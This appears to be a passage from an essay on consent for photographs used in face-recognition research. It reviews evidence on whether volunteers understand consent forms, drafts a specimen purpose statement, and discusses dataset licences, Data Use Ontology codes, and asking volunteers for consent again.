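The medium form's advantage over both others was statistically significant. Its plain words, length or tables could explain its advantage over the long form, because Emanuel and colleagues changed all of these together. The short form was just as plain, so plainness alone can't explain the medium form's success. More of the short form's readers wanted to know about the study's procedures, which suggests that it left out too much. The HIV study may have found no improvement because even its short form needed a ninth-grade reading level.

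At least 93% of people in each of the three groups felt well informed, although readers of the long form got about a third of the questions wrong. A ticked box marked "I have read and understood this statement" is therefore very weak evidence to the creator that the person understood it.

Layered notices give the main points first and link to the details. The review *Comparative Effectiveness of eConsent* describes two studies in which linking key terms to extra information on a tablet made no significant difference to understanding. Layout can matter, though, because in another study in the review, text with line spacing, bold type and bullet points worked better than a flowchart. Layers may still be worth having for people who want the full legal text, as long as no important limit appears only behind a link.

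Results for video are mixed. In one trial described in *Electronic informed consent*, people who received the information by video scored 64% two weeks later, while those who received it in writing or had staff read it to them scored 40%. But in a trial with 921 young people in Zimbabwe, reported in *Acceptability and effectiveness of a study information video*, the video and paper groups both averaged 25.4 out of 30. The evidence for illustrated notices is mostly opinion. Research staff and ethics board members interviewed for *Qualitative assessment of proposed visual key information pages for informed consent* found illustrated pages clearer and less overwhelming, but the interviews did not measure volunteers' understanding.

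People also struggle to apply the information they are given. In *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research*, participants answered about 90% of the factual questions correctly, but only about 35% correctly answered the one question that required an inference, whether they had watched a video or read a form. That one question may just have been hard. Still, a volunteer has to make the same kind of inference to realize that "research on face recognition" could lead to a phone maker's product, so a good statement should mention such uses explicitly.

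A short quiz before signing would show whether people understood the purpose statement. *Improving Translation and Cultural Appropriateness of Spanish‐Language Consent Materials for Biobanks* reports an average of 13 correct answers out of 15, but the mistakes were often about large-scale data sharing, the project's purpose and whether participants would be told when somebody used their data. These are the main subjects of a purpose statement, so a person could score well overall and still misunderstand the most important parts.

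The quiz could ask about specific uses of the photographs, such as whether a phone company may train its software on them. Staff would explain any mistake and then ask about a different use, so that volunteers could not just repeat the correction. If many volunteers got the same question wrong, the creator would need to rewrite the statement.

If the pictures will be kept after the study ends, the purpose statement needs to give the date when they will be deleted. People who pose for a study might assume that the pictures will be deleted when it ends, and not think to ask. Similarly, in *Health care users' acceptance of broad consent for storage of biological materials*, a study in Uganda, almost half the participants believed that laboratories destroyed their samples straight after testing.

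### A specimen statement and the five later uses

The following statement, of about 160 words, is for the volunteer who was asked to pose "for research on face recognition":

> We are photographing 500 adults to study face recognition software, which checks who someone is or finds them in a crowd. We will store your age and skin tone with your pictures. University researchers we approve may use your pictures to train this software for their studies and to check whether it makes more mistakes for some skin tones or ages. They may not pass on the pictures or trained software, publish your face, label traits such as your ethnicity, or make new pictures of you. Nobody may use your pictures to build products or help police identify people. We forbid every other use unless you later agree to it. If you don't answer when we ask, we will leave your pictures out. Everyone must delete the pictures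 by 31 December 2036. You can withdraw sooner by email, phone or post, and we will delete your pictures and tell the researchers using them to do the same. We cannot change published results or undo the effect of your pictures on software already trained.

The academics who measure errors by skin tone may go ahead if the creator approves them. The volunteer in the earlier example privately meant to exclude this work, but the old information sheet gave them no reason to mention it. With the new wording, they would read about skin tone before signing and could object or decline. The three accounts of consent disagreed about this use only because the volunteer and the researcher had different things in mind, and the new wording makes such a misunderstanding much less likely.

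The phone maker may not train its unlocking software on the pictures. A harder case is a university team that tests the finished software and publishes the error rates. The statement allows this because the team is checking for mistakes, not building a product, even though the company might use the results to improve its software. The team would have to run the test itself, because it may not send the company the pictures.

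The police contractor is excluded by name. The volunteer was happy for the police to benefit, so the creator permits less than the volunteer would have. This wrongs nobody, because a creator has no duty to arrange every use a volunteer would accept. University research on finding people in crowds could still help the police indirectly, through published methods. Volunteers can at least learn from the opening sentence that they would be contributing to that kind of research.

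The statement also excludes the group that wants to add ethnicity labels. Banning all new labels would have stopped researchers from marking the position of the eyes, which many recognition methods need. "Traits" is a better word than "labels", although people could disagree about whether a hairstyle is a trait.

The image generator breaks two limits in the purpose statement. Researchers may not make new pictures of the volunteer, and they may train only face recognition software. Without the second limit, a company could train a generator on the volunteer's face and promise to produce only pictures of other people.

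The test also shows that the statement requires users to delete the pictures in 2036, but not the software they have trained on them. A creator who wanted the software deleted too would have to add that requirement. The statement also omits the funder, the risk of leaks and most of what European law requires. Those can go in the rest of the consent form, which doesn't need to be long. Beskow, Friedman and colleagues (2010), in *Developing a Simplified Consent Form for Biobanking*, fitted everything that US regulations and good practice called for into two pages.

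### Terms that bind the dataset's users

A statement addressed to volunteers doesn't bind the people who later download the pictures, so the dataset's creator has to turn each promise into a condition of access, ideally by copying the sentences word for word. The creator should also distribute the statement with the pictures. Chen, Yoshida and Takada (2023), in *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning*, tried to identify the licences of 40 well-known image datasets and could not do so for many of them.

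Conditions work better if somebody reviews each request for access, as *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* recommends. With the specimen statement, a reviewer would ask where the applicant works, what they want the software to do, whether a company is paying for the work and who will receive the trained model. The review takes time and an applicant can lie, but the creator could point to a signed answer if the pictures turned up in a product.

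Ordinary licence terms are often too vague for this. Benjamin, Gagnon and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Standardization of Data Licenses*, ask whether fundamental research by a company's employee is commercial, and whether university research becomes commercial if the university later patents the result. Most licences don't settle either question. Their alternative, the Montreal Data License, has the creator grant or withhold specific rights. They include the following:

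- Labelling is adding tags or other information to the data.
- Distribution is giving the data to others.
- Benchmarking allows training a model to measure how well it performs, but not reusing the trained model.
- Research allows creating and improving models, but not putting them or their output to practical use.
- Publication allows sharing those models with others, who may use them only for research or publication.
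- Output commercialisation allows selling a model's results but not the model.
- Model commercialisation allows selling the model itself or building it into a product.

The specimen's creator would grant the rights to label, benchmark and do research, and withhold all other rights. The limits would expressly cover trained models, a point that the licences of DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M left unclear.

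However, the Montreal rights can't replace a purpose statement, because they mostly distinguish uses by what happens to the data and the model, and hardly at all by the task. A university team studying errors and another studying how to recognise ethnic groups would both need only the research right. That right also lets users make new datasets, which could include computer-generated faces, from a model's output under the same restrictions. The creator would therefore have to add the forbidden tasks and the ban on labelling traits as extra restrictions, which the licence permits. Even then, volunteers should not have to read the licence, since many would take "publication" to mean printing their picture.

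Benjamin and colleagues also admit that clear terms can't make up for a dataset creator's violation of people's privacy, and give IBM's Flickr collection as an example. A licence is a contract, so it may not bind somebody who finds a leaked copy. Where the law allows, a creator could write the agreement so that the people pictured can enforce it themselves, rather than relying on the creator to sue.

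### Codes that software can check

In 2016, genomics researchers proposed 19 codes for the uses of genetic data that consent terms permit, according to *Getting your DUCs in a row*. These codes became the basis of the Data Use Ontology, a standard list of terms that both people and software can read. *The Data Use Ontology to streamline responsible access to human biomedical datasets* (Lawson, Cabili and colleagues, 2021) describes its 25 terms. Some are permissions, such as "general research use" or research on a particular disease. Others modify a permission, for instance by limiting it to non-profit use.

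The terms form a hierarchy, so software can compare a dataset's codes with a request. A request for health research passes if participants permitted general research, which includes health research, but a request for general research fails if they permitted only research on one disease. *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management* describes a system in which software makes this comparison alongside a human committee.

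The codes address the problem of committees interpreting the same restriction differently. Lawson and colleagues report that some committees interpreted a ban on "commercial use" as excluding companies, while others interpreted it as excluding commercial purposes, regardless of who the user was. The codes matched about 96% of the consent terms in the datasets that one evaluation examined. Adoption is harder to judge. Lawson and colleagues count over 200,000 datasets with codes, but 203,900 of these belong to a Japanese network that treats every sample as a separate dataset. The other organisations with published counts had about 2,500 coded datasets in total.

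Creators of image datasets can now use the same method. In February 2026, MLCommons (2026), a consortium that sets standards for machine learning, announced a new version of Croissant, a format for describing datasets to software. Descriptions in the new version can include Data Use Ontology codes and more detailed rules. About 700,000 datasets have Croissant descriptions, but that figure doesn't show how many state conditions of use.

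A face dataset would need new codes, because the existing ones come from medicine. Codes for identity checks, searches of crowds, police use and image generation would be a reasonable start. They would have to be quite narrow, because in a hierarchy, permission under a single code for "face recognition research" would cover every kind of face recognition that nobody had thought to exclude.

Codes can also be wrong without anyone noticing. In one example in MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026), the policy is meant to allow general non-commercial research, but the code given is the one for health, medical or biomedical research. Software that followed the code would turn away researchers whom the policy was meant to admit. With a face dataset, the opposite error could admit users whom the volunteers had refused. Somebody should check the codes against the purpose statement, and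 the statement should prevail if they conflict. Software also can't tell whether applicants are describing their plans honestly.

### New uses and unused data

The specimen lists what is allowed and requires new permission for everything else, so it doesn't depend on predicting every future use. Nobody could list them all. A dataset creator in 2010, for example, could hardly have mentioned image generators. Describing tasks by kind also keeps the list from going out of date too quickly, because each description covers new methods for the same task.

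Somebody still has to decide whether the list covers a proposal, and the creator may be tempted to interpret it broadly. An independent reviewer or a board of participants would be a better judge. Asking for consent again can also reduce the number of participants, as it can with dynamic consent. If three-quarters of the 500 volunteers replied and four-fifths of those agreed, the new project would have 300 people, and the researchers might have to replace the other 200.

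The other objection is that narrow purposes waste useful data. Collecting pictures with consent is expensive, and a use that the statement forbids might have helped people. Lawson and colleagues make a similar argument about rare diseases. Some patients want codes specific to their illness, but data available for general research are more likely to lead to a discovery that helps those patients.

The argument is stronger for rare diseases than for faces. A patient who permits general research also permits research on their own disease, and probably welcomes most of the rest. Broad permission to use a face would cover uses that many volunteers would strongly oppose, such as helping the police search a crowd. The Houston genome trial suggests that many people prefer narrower sharing once they know they can choose it. Researchers lose something when people choose narrower sharing, but the choice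 belongs to the people in the pictures.

A creator can, however, make a statement narrower than volunteers want. The specimen bars a phone maker from using the pictures to test its own software for bias, although Sony allows this with FHIBE and some volunteers would probably be glad to help. The creator could add an optional box for this use: "Companies may also use my pictures to test their products for unfair mistakes, but not to train them." Volunteers who left the box empty could still take part, and the creator would give companies only the pictures of those who ticked it.
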